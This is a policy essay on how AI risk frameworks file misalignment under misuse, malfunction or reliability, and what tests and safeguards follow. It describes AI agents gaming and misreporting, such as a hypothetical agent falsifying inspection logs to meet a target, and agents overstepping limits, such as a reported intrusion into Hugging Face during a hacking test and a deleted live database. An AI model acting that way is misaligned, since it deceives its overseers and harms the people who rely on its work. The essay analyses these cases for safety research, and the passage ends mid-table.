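# What is lost when AI misalignment is recast as misuse, malfunction or unreliability

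## What misuse, malfunction, reliability and misalignment mean in AI risk lists

An AI risk list groups the ways AI might cause harm into categories. Governments use these lists when deciding what to regulate, and AI companies use them when deciding what to test before releasing a model. In these lists, misuse is when a user deliberately causes harm with an AI system. A malfunction is when a system fails to work as intended. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task correctly. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues objectives or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend.

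Regulators have long experience with misuse, malfunction and reliability in cars, medicines and industrial machinery, but not with misalignment, a term from AI research. Recasting means describing a misalignment risk under an established heading, such as misuse, cyber risk, malfunction or reliability. Official lists, company frameworks and laws often do this. It is not necessarily a mistake, because the headings overlap and careful authors distinguish them differently.

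### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Asking who wanted the harm and who knew about it separates most cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, divides risks roughly this way. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. The risk arises mainly because "the user is an adversary". In misalignment, the system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend, and the risk arises mainly because "the AI is an adversary".

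A mistake, in the same scheme, is harm that the system causes without realising it. An agent running a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and so overload the line and burn it out, causing an outage that nobody wanted or foresaw. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to the complexity of the real world. Structural risks, their remaining area, arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. For instance, people might gradually hand over political and economic responsibilities to AI until they have lost control of them. Incentives and culture drive these risks.

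Shah and colleagues define what it means for software to "know" something without relying on a theory of machine minds. They ask whether the reason for a harmful output was intrinsic or extrinsic to the system. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to identify it. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system had no information about. For example, a joke about death counts as a mistake if the system had no information that the user was at a funeral.

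This definition of misalignment covers much more than deliberate deceit. It includes a model that rejects more loan applications from a minority group because some part of it responds to applicants' protected status, and a model that flatters its users because human raters rewarded agreement during training.

Shah and colleagues wanted to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, so they sorted them by which actor has bad intent rather than by subject matter, such as hacking. To counter misuse, a developer tests whether a model can help with something dangerous. If it can, the developer keeps bad actors away from that ability by training the model to refuse, vetting users and guarding the model's files against theft. To address misalignment, the developer tries to train the right goals into the model and, in case that fails, monitors it and limits its access, much as a security team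 would treat an employee it did not trust. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, including staged deployment and automatic checks on actions before they take effect. They leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm.

They accept that the categories can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. In such a case, they would start with the countermeasures from both areas.

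### The International AI Safety Report's three groups

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific report on AI risks that governments agreed to support at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from experts nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. Both full editions (Bengio, 2025; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sort risks into malicious use (misuse), malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society and include effects on jobs. The 2025 edition lists reliability, bias and loss of control under malfunctions. The 2026 edition narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, leaving only reliability and loss of control in that category.

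Bengio separates malicious use from malfunction by whether a person meant harm, observing that serious risks can arise even when users have no harmful intention. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent and a system that escapes human control therefore both count as malfunctions. This lets an official classify an event without first settling what the machine knew. But it also merges two of DeepMind's areas, mistakes and misalignment, at the top level, leaving misalignment without its own heading. DeepMind counts the biased loan model as misalignment, for example, whereas in the 2025 edition it would fall under malfunctions, as bias.

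Bengio and colleagues define malfunction and reliability broadly in the 2026 edition. A malfunction is a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, resulting in incorrect or harmful outputs or a disruption. Their glossary defines reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. Taken literally, these definitions make almost any harmful misaligned behaviour a malfunction, and much of it also a lapse in reliability. But their examples of unreliability are narrower. They list hallucination (fabricated information given as fact), failures of basic reasoning, failures on unfamiliar inputs, errors in using software tools, and miscoordination or conflict among several agents. None of these clearly covers an agent that competently and deliberately does the wrong thing.

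Misalignment falls under loss of control. Bengio defines loss-of-control scenarios as hypothetical future ones in which one or more AI systems end up running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 wording, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". An incident that staff can quickly stop and clean up meets neither definition. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets a lower threshold in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its brief on the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents into the systems of the company Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." an autonomous system.

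Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Misalignment concerns the propensity. "Loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems are 'misaligned'", they write, meaning that the systems' goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal.

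Misalignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for loss of control. A misaligned system may be too weak or too well contained to escape control, and an obedient system could undermine control because someone instructed it to. The 2025 edition also describes a passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising decisions they have delegated, even though no system resists them.

Bengio wrote in 2025 that "existing AI systems often exhibit misalignment to some degree", and in the same chapter that no existing system was capable of undermining human control. An official who looks for misalignment only under loss of control may miss these present-day cases, because that heading covers catastrophes, most of them still hypothetical when the 2025 and 2026 editions appeared. The 2026 edition refers readers to its reliability section for current cases of unintended behaviour. Yet its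 explanation of misalignment under loss of control uses one such case, an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them.

Both editions trace misalignment to two main causes. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around the game, but it had learned to head for that spot instead of the coin.

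The coin example also shows why confusing misalignment with error can be harmful. Mistakes come from a lack of skill or information, so Shah and colleagues say that a major part of reducing them is "simply to make AI systems more capable". But that may not reduce misalignment, and may make it worse. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that their training accidentally rewards. However, Bengio had noted a year earlier that human feedback had greatly reduced some forms of misalignment, such as offensive outputs.

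### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it does something when it has the chance and nobody asked for it.

An instructor can find out whether a driver can handle a car at 150 kilometres an hour by taking them to a track and telling them to accelerate. This doesn't show how often the driver speeds on an empty road at night, because skill at high speed doesn't determine how often someone breaks the limit. To learn that, somebody has to observe the driver on ordinary journeys, preferably without the driver noticing.

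For misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend that evaluators set the model dangerous tasks directly and work hard to draw out its full ability, because a motivated criminal would do the same. That is a sensible way to study bad users, since they ask for what they want. A test of propensity has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave and leave the choice to it. The result loses much of its value if the model recognises the test, which Bengio and colleagues report models now regularly do.

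### One case under every heading

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, to arrange safety inspections for 200 lifts. The manager tells it to have 95 per cent of them inspected by the end of the month. On the last evening, inspectors have visited 188 lifts, or 94 per cent. The agent, which has permission to edit the inspection log, records visits to two more lifts that no inspector has seen, reports 190 out of 200 and marks the task complete. A tenant notices a few weeks later, and the case reaches an official who has to classify it.

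| Heading | When it fits | What the official asks next |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The manager, or an intruder on the manager's account, wanted false entries | Who gave the instruction? Would the agent refuse it next time? |
| Cyber risk | The agent changed data that it should not have been able to change | Which permissions did it hold, and who can tighten them? |
| Mistake | The agent took two bookings for completed visits | What information did it lack? |
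| Malfunction | The agent departed from what its maker or user intended, for whatever reason | What failed, who else runs this version, and when will there be a fix? |
| Reliability | The agent usually does the job correctly, and here it did not | How many entries in a thousand are wrong, and is that tolerable? |
| Structural risk | Bonuses depend on the target and nobody audits the log | Who set the incentives? |
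| Misalignment | The agent was after the reported figure, and knew in DeepMind's sense that its maker did not intend false entries | Does it falsify records in other jobs? Does it stop when it seems to be under observation? What in its training rewarded this? |
| Loss of control | Nobody can stop the agent or repair the damage, except at extreme cost | Can staff shut it down, and what else can it reach? |

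As described, the case counts as a malfunction, and also as a structural risk if the bonuses are real. It is not misuse, because no user wanted false entries. Staff can switch the agent off and correct the log, so it does not meet either edition's definition of loss of control.

Reliability is the more misleading label. Two wrong entries in 200 are an error rate of 1 per cent, which might be acceptable for data entry. An auditor who only counts errors will miss that both raised the score and that they stopped exactly when it reached the target, a pattern that is unusual for clerical errors.

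A mistake and misalignment leave the same two false lines in the log, so the official cannot tell them apart by reading it. It could help to rerun the agent on a month in which inspectors really do visit 191 lifts and a few bookings are still outstanding. An agent that confuses bookings with visits will probably still log some bookings as visits, while one that was trying to reach 191 has no further reason to invent any. But an official who has already filed the case as a clerical error has little reason to run that test. Shah and colleagues describe a larger-scale example of the same conduct, in which an AI planner fabricates polls and hides negative feedback to get its design for a city adopted. They class it as misalignment because the system is aware that most people would not like the plan.

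Officials can look under more than one heading, and a good investigator examining a malfunction may well end up asking what goal the AI agent was pursuing. Whether institutions do this in practice is an empirical question. So is whether the heading changes what developers measure, what they build safeguards to prevent and what they have to report. It is also an open question whether, after a misalignment risk has entered a document under another name, the category later widens to include the model's own objectives or propensities. Some people think recasting removes the hazard from the documents but not from the world. Others think that misalignment was always a kind of malfunction, or that the categories were poor to begin with. A more hopeful view is that a familiar heading gets the concern into official documents, and that its full content returns in later versions.

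## The view that recasting removes the hazard

On this view, a new label changes what people look for, so misalignment can disappear from an organisation's tests and records while its models behave as before. The argument is strongest as a chain of steps. The label determines what cause of harm people imagine, which determines what they test for. The tests determine the safeguards, and the safeguards determine what counts as an incident. If every step holds, a company could follow its own rules and still have no way of noticing a model with the wrong objective.

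### The imagined cause

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher David Krueger asked people to stop dividing catastrophic AI risks into accidents and misuse. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that some such distinction was worth keeping because listeners so often misunderstand which kind of catastrophe the speaker means. He distinguished cases where an artificial general intelligence kills everyone and the people who switched it on wanted that from cases where they did not. Byrnes reported that "normal people" tend to assume that any talk of extinction means the deliberate kind, because the other sounds like science fiction, and that they go on assuming it "even after the first 25 times that I insist" otherwise. Another commenter, lc, had also noticed that laypeople take the main danger to be bad actors using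 AI for evil, when the speaker means that people fail to align the AI at all.

Krueger thought that listeners might also hear "boring old robustness problems", which is close to the reliability heading.

Specialists who design tests can also leave out the model's own objective, usually by choosing a narrower scope, though they are presumably harder to confuse than the lay audiences in these anecdotes. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of the physical dangers of AI coding agents, starts from where the harmful intent comes from, which "determines the threat model" (the account of who might cause harm and how). It lists three possibilities: a well-meaning user who does not realise that an instruction is dangerous, a malicious user, and an outsider who plants instructions in material that the agent reads. It does not include a case in which the user is careful, the material contains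 no planted instructions and the agent itself prefers a harmful route.

### The test

If the harm is assumed to come from a person, the obvious thing to measure is how much the model helps that person. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary advance along a path to misuse. The framework excludes the behaviour of autonomous agents over long tasks, where a model would have the most opportunity to act on an objective of its own.

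Testers have three main ways to study misuse in weapons and hacking, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). They can give the model automated questions and tasks, ask experts to play the attacker, or run a human uplift trial. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group who do not, to measure how much the model increases a person's ability to do something harmful. The organisers tell the volunteers what to attempt, so the trial shows what a person and a model can achieve together, but not what the model would attempt alone.

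OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, follows the same reasoning. OpenAI writes a threat model for each Tracked Category, a type of risk for which it sets thresholds and required safeguards. It then tries to measure "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. But removing a model's refusals changes how it behaves, so testers learn little about what the released version would do unasked.

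The tests a company runs depend on whether it suspects a person or a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) advises AI companies on two threats from models they use internally: a rogue employee and a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. It sorts the evidence on each into means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of an employee's motive comes from security vetting and records of past violations. Evidence of a model's motive comes from "honeypot" tests, which tempt the model with an apparent chance to misbehave, from studies of its internal workings, and from records of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. Either threat could end in the same harm, such as the theft of the model's weights, but a company that considered only the employee would have no reason to run a honeypot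 test.

Testers who imagine a defect tend to look for wrong answers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a chapter on unsafe propensities that names poorly defined objectives as one cause, but it presents these propensities largely as a threat to reliability. It reports only one assessment, described as an initial step, which tests whether the model makes statements that contradict what it learned in training. That propensity is worth measuring, but a model could answer every question truthfully and still switch off a safety check that was slowing down its work.

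### The safeguard and the incident

Another commenter under Krueger's post, zeshen, defended the accident and misuse labels because they point to different remedies. Better safety protocols might prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, whereas school shootings call for legislation and security. This is a good reason to have the labels, but it means mislabeling a problem can lead to the wrong remedy.

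When OpenAI finds that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, its rules call for security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring of requests and account bans. These measures restrict what a bad user can get, but they don't require anyone to limit what an agent can do for an honest user or to check its actions afterwards. If engineers assume that the harm comes from a defect, they will correct the model and test it again, but they may not ask whether it has learned to behave well or only to pass the test.

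*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from other high-risk industries. The companies scored between 10 and 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse, and between 0 and 30 per cent for measures against loss of control, with a median of 6 per cent. The chain would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of preventing loss of control. Stelling and colleagues note that effective measures against it are still an open research question, and that a company's published commitments may not match its practice.

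Safeguards also determine what records a company keeps. A filter produces a log of blocked requests, and a team that investigates users produces a list of banned accounts. OpenAI suggests judging its safeguards against malicious users partly by how many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) it finds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 of its framework that monitoring should draw on "misuse or misuse attempt incidents", among other evidence. An agent that breaks rules while working for an honest user adds nothing to such counts. In the lift inspection example, the property company would probably report a software fault and close the case once somebody had corrected the log.

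This last link is supported more by reasoning than by observation, and some lawmakers have avoided the problem. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law expressly includes risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It also gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, but these deadlines only help if somebody recognises the event as an incident.

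### Attempts and success

A simple model shows what a misuse test leaves out:

expected harms = attempts × chance of success per attempt

A misuse test measures the chance that an attempt succeeds and assumes that a human makes the attempt. The number of attempts a misaligned agent makes depends on how likely it is to try and on how many times people run it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that malicious users make 1,000 attempts a year to cause serious harm with a model, and that 1 per cent succeed, causing 10 harms. The company then installs a filter that stops 99 per cent of the attempts. Ten get through, and the expected number of harms falls to 0.1.

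Suppose also that people run the model as an agent ten million times a year on ordinary work, and that it attempts the same harm without being asked once in every million runs. This adds 10 attempts a year and, at the same success rate, 0.1 harms. The filter stops none of these attempts, because it looks for malicious requests and these runs contain none.

| Invented scenario | Harms from malicious users | Harms from unprompted attempts | Total |
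|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Filter stops 99% of malicious attempts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Same filter, propensity ten times higher | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Without the filter, unprompted attempts cause about 1 per cent of the harm, so the company is right to deal with malicious users first. With the filter, they cause half. If a new version of the model is ten times as likely to make an unprompted attempt, total harm rises more than fivefold, and unprompted attempts cause about 90 per cent of it. Yet if the company repeats its misuse tests on the new version, it will again find a 1 per cent success rate and a filter that stops 99 per cent of malicious attempts.

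Propensity can change a great deal while capability stays the same. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents tasks with a safe tool and a harmful one, told them either would do the job, and explicitly warned them against the harmful one. They then made the safe tool return errors and put the agents under pressure, such as a deadline. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 per cent on their measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool. When they gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the same functions and warnings, its score rose to 59.3 per cent. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these percentages don't estimate how often models choose harmful tools in everyday use.

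Rates of misbehaviour in everyday use may be far lower and much harder to measure. If an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a one in a thousand chance of catching it, and a tester would need about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. This let them forecast rare behaviours, including attempts to seek power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But such a forecast would be too low if the model recognised the test and behaved better during it.

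The example assumes that users and agents succeed equally often, which may not be true. Inside an AI company, an agent may already have access to code, security controls and training systems that an outside attacker would first have to gain access to. But an agent acting alone has no human accomplice to help when it gets stuck.

The model also explains why capability tests are useful against misalignment. If the chance of success is zero, it does not matter how often the agent tries. OpenAI accordingly lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments that could show that a misaligned model would be safe. That argument weakens as models improve. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A model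 can reach that threshold by finding and developing ways into many well-defended real-world systems without human help, and how often such a model tries matters a great deal.

### Critics of misuse-centred tests

Several writers in 2025 and 2026 criticised the emphasis on capability and misuse, for different reasons. Sehwag and colleagues worry that a capability result can quickly go out of date, because a model may hide what it can do or gain abilities from further training and new tools. They therefore treat the agent itself as the threat. They also found that a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its propensity for harm.

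*VirtualCrime* (2026), which puts models in simulated criminal scenarios, supports this. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were almost equally good at carrying out individual steps but differed widely in how inclined they were to do more harm than necessary. A company that picks a less capable model because it seems safer may therefore get one that is just as inclined to cause harm, and that model could later gain the missing skill through further training or better supporting software.

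In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured four fairly harmless propensities, such as risk aversion and a bias towards red or blue, and found that capability and propensity together predicted a model's performance better than either did alone. This suggests that evaluators who measure only capability miss useful information, though it does not show that misaligned models are dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly argues that evaluators must assess a system's propensity to use a dangerous capability in order to judge how likely that capability is to cause harm.

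OpenAI's framework has drawn more specific criticism. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the previous version dealt with misuse after release and had only one sentence on alignment. He thought the new version was much better, but objected that OpenAI might accept good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment. A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI has named and can measure. A company working from such a list could miss an objective that nobody had thought to include.

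Some people who propose misuse tests accept this limit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says that its proposal is aimed at misuse and does not address misalignment, and that capability tests alone may reveal little about a deceptive model.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls for more attention to human users, arguing that researchers often check whether a model produces dangerous text but rarely measure how much harm people could do with its help. If so, testers may be neglecting misuse as well as misalignment, and the way risks are classified would not be the only problem.

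### Whether a heading binds anyone's tests

One could object that the heading a risk is filed under doesn't limit what engineers can test, and that a sensible company will investigate a worrying result under any heading. OpenAI's recent conduct gives this objection some support. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that the evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, together with the July intrusion at Hugging Face, had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. A finding filed under cyber risk therefore helped to prompt work on misalignment.

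But OpenAI's written rules do attach different duties to different headings. Its framework describes safeguards against a misaligned model, such as monitoring an agent's actions and restricting its permissions. Whether the company must use them depends on which Tracked Category has reached the "High" threshold:

| Category at the High threshold | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
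|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes, before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, for external release | Yes, for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

A model with the same propensities could face different requirements depending on which of its skills had reached the High threshold. The omission is strangest for self-improvement, which OpenAI itself links to human control of AI systems. As a partial exception, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards, whichever category is High, if a model can carry out long tasks without human direction, but the framework lists this only as a "potential response".

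This shows that headings affect what a company promises to do. To find out whether they also affect which tests it runs, a researcher could study a case where a company drops a heading and little else changes. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its usage policies and other measures. Mowshowitz found its reasons unconvincing. A researcher could count the persuasion tests in OpenAI's safety reports before and after the change, and compare them with those of companies that kept the category. A sharp fall at OpenAI alone would suggest that the heading had mattered, while a steady number would favour the filing-label view.

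Release decisions would be even stronger evidence. If a company regularly delays release for capabilities above a threshold, but not for equally serious propensities that no threshold covers, then how it classifies a problem affects its decisions as well as its record-keeping.

Even then, the causation might be reversed, with some companies leaving misalignment off their lists because they lack a good test for it. OpenAI will track a category only if it can measure the relevant capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere, another AI company, left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because it considered research on their likelihood immature. Better propensity tests would help to separate the two explanations. If measurement was the obstacle, companies would be expected to start using the new tests in their release decisions. If they run the tests but still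 base those decisions on capability alone, the heading is the more likely explanation.

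## The view that misalignment is a malfunction, or that the categories should go

Recasting misalignment loses something only if misalignment was a sound category, and two groups of writers doubt that it was. Some engineers and security specialists see a misaligned system as another product that does not do what its makers wanted, and think "malfunction" describes it well enough. Some AI safety researchers object instead to the line between misuse and misalignment, because in the scenarios that worry them most, people and AI systems cause the harm together. If either group is right, it matters little that an official list has no separate heading for misalignment.

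### Malfunction in the Loss of Control Playbook

The most careful case for "malfunction" comes from researchers who take misalignment very seriously. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research argue that people are unlikely to lose control of an AI system unless it malfunctions. They compare the situation to a bomb, with a malfunction as the spark and what they call a "state of vulnerability" as the explosive. In this state, a system has enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them by itself. A society could live in this state for some time without harm.

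Stix and colleagues divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended for some reason other than its goals. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. When users asked what a certain very rare string of letters referred to, the answer explained the word "distribute". That answer did not result from any goal, good or bad. They also class failures of reliability as pure malfunction.

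This gives misalignment a named place under malfunction, which it lacks in the International AI Safety Report. It also supports the warning that even if researchers solved alignment, a powerful system would still have to run for its whole service life without one serious pure malfunction, and nobody could prove in advance that it would. A government that prepared only for AI systems with bad goals would be unprepared for pure malfunctions.

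The measures that Stix and colleagues recommend for the present don't depend on the cause either. They think the science of capabilities and propensities is too unsettled to guide officials, so they focus on what officials can already decide: where people use a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. An army that lets an AI system transcribe archived documents takes a much smaller risk than one that lets it help select targets. An agent without an email account can't send a harmful email, whether because of a bad goal or a software fault. If the same restriction works against both, officials don't need to know which to expect. That is a good reason to think the choice of safeguard depends less on the heading a risk is placed under than the argument linking the two suggests.

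It is less clear that the division itself describes how AI systems fail. Stix and colleagues derived it from two official texts and wanted it to fit both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI traces loss of control to misalignment, among other things, while the International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions. The division reconciles the two texts sensibly, but it can't serve as independent evidence that they put misalignment in the right place.

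They also expect their restrictions to weaken. Companies and governments will want to give useful systems more access, and a very advanced system might persuade people to grant it further permissions or find a way round the limits by itself. The danger that a system will get round its own restrictions comes almost entirely from misalignment, since a malfunction triggered by a rare string of letters does not lead a system to talk an administrator into giving it a password. One set of restrictions may therefore be enough for both kinds of malfunction while systems are weak, but the difference between them matters more as systems become more capable.

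### The engineering case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, approach AI much as engineers approach other powerful technologies. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they object to treating it as a separate species.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out how to measure whether an AI agent is dependable. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where certifiers want to know how a machine fails as well as how often. They measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task, whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do. Across the 15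 models they tested, released over 24 months, accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly.

One of the failures that prompted their work occurred when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Stix and colleagues mention what appears to be the same event, and say it could count as a loss of control under the EU's code. Unreliability and loss of control are both appealing descriptions, because the assistant was undependable and its user could not direct it.

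The scoring rules show how far a reliability test can reach. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run an agent several times on each task, work out the share of runs in which it succeeds, *p*, and average this quantity over all tasks:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An honest agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of runs scores 0.36. The lift inspection agent from earlier would score 1 if it falsified the log whenever it fell short and the checker read only the log, because every run would be counted as a success.

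This is no flaw in the formula, which measures steadiness and nothing else. A separate safety score can pick up the falsified entries. A language model reads the record of each run, looks for breaches of a list of rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, and grades their severity. The score is then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a breach × average severity of the breaches)

With a severity of 1 for the worst breaches and 0.25 for the mildest, an agent that commits one of the worst in 100 runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four of the mildest. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere don't hide a rare disaster. But like the auditor's error count in the lift example, the score is the same whether or not the breaches improved the agent's results. The researchers state that value alignment is outside their scope,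 and they use "safety" to mean only that failures do limited damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan made their fullest statement on misalignment after the summer's incidents at AI companies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they call the incidents "primarily a security story". They argue that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and that companies' next dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani described alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

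None of this makes misalignment an unsound category. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the incidents hold lessons about an alignment failure as well as a security failure, and they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. Their argument is about where to spend money. Someone could accept it and still want to know how often an agent tries to get around its controls, if only to decide how strong the controls should be.

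### Newport's unreliable planner

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport goes further and denies that anything went "rogue" in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. A language model on its own only produces text. A program called a harness sends the model a description of the hacking challenge and prompts it for the next step. The harness carries out the reply with real software tools, sends back the result and prompts the model again. This loop can run for days without supervision.

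In a longer version of the argument, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport attributes the problem to how language models learn. They learn to produce text that could plausibly have appeared in their training data, and a plausible plan is not necessarily one that people would approve of. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server would understand that the point is to assess the server, and would never steal the answers instead. But a model's training data may include many riddles in which the trick is to do something unexpected. Companies train models further to correct this, but Newport thinks such training is too crude to teach them complicated human norms.

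Newport compares the companies to someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog to tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, people call the owner a fool rather than say the dog has gone rogue. Tesla's driving software, by contrast, plans in other ways and has never decided to ignore traffic laws in pursuit of its own goals. Newport concludes that agents driven by language models "are not reliable systems" and that running them unwatched was negligent.

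The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, used an older engineering term, "normal accident", which the sociologist Charles Perrow coined for accidents that are almost unavoidable in complex, tightly connected systems.

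These are reasonable criticisms of OpenAI, but they don't remove misalignment from the explanation. Newport writes in passing that the plans of language models "are often misaligned with our intentions", which is close to the definition that AI researchers use. A reader replied under the first post that no malice was necessary. A competent system can do great damage by pursuing a goal too narrowly. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the event "a textbook-perfect example" of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

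The dispute over terms rests on a factual question about whether the odd plans tend towards any particular result. If a model merely writes plausible text, many of its odd plans should be useless. If training has rewarded success however it was achieved, they should tend to raise the score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, explains how the second pattern could arise by saying that developers use rewards to make models more helpful, and some models learn to cheat on a test because they put winning above the rules.

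Newport's evidence of unpredictability is that agents in this hacking test often broke in through a weakness other than the one the testers had suggested. That evidence includes only the unexpected plans that worked, so it can't settle whether the agents were unpredictable or tended in one direction. OpenAI's later explanation fits a tendency better. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

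The comparison with a dog may also be a poor one. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the July case with one at Anthropic and finds that in each the model carried on "past the point at which its own reasoning had flagged a problem". If that is right, the system already contained the information that something was wrong. By Google DeepMind's test of what a system knows, that would suggest misalignment rather than an innocent mistake.

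### Succeeding at the wrong thing

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "malfunction". Take a hospital that uses an AI agent to arrange appointments. Its written target is that at least 90 per cent of patients should have a first appointment within 14 days of the date on which their referral enters the system. The agent could go wrong in three ways:

| What goes wrong | What the agent does | Patients "on time" |
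|---|---|---|
| It fails the written specification | It misreads some dates and books those patients too late | 82% |
| It meets the specification but fails the designer's purpose | It treats urgent and routine cases alike, because nobody wrote urgency into the target | 93% |
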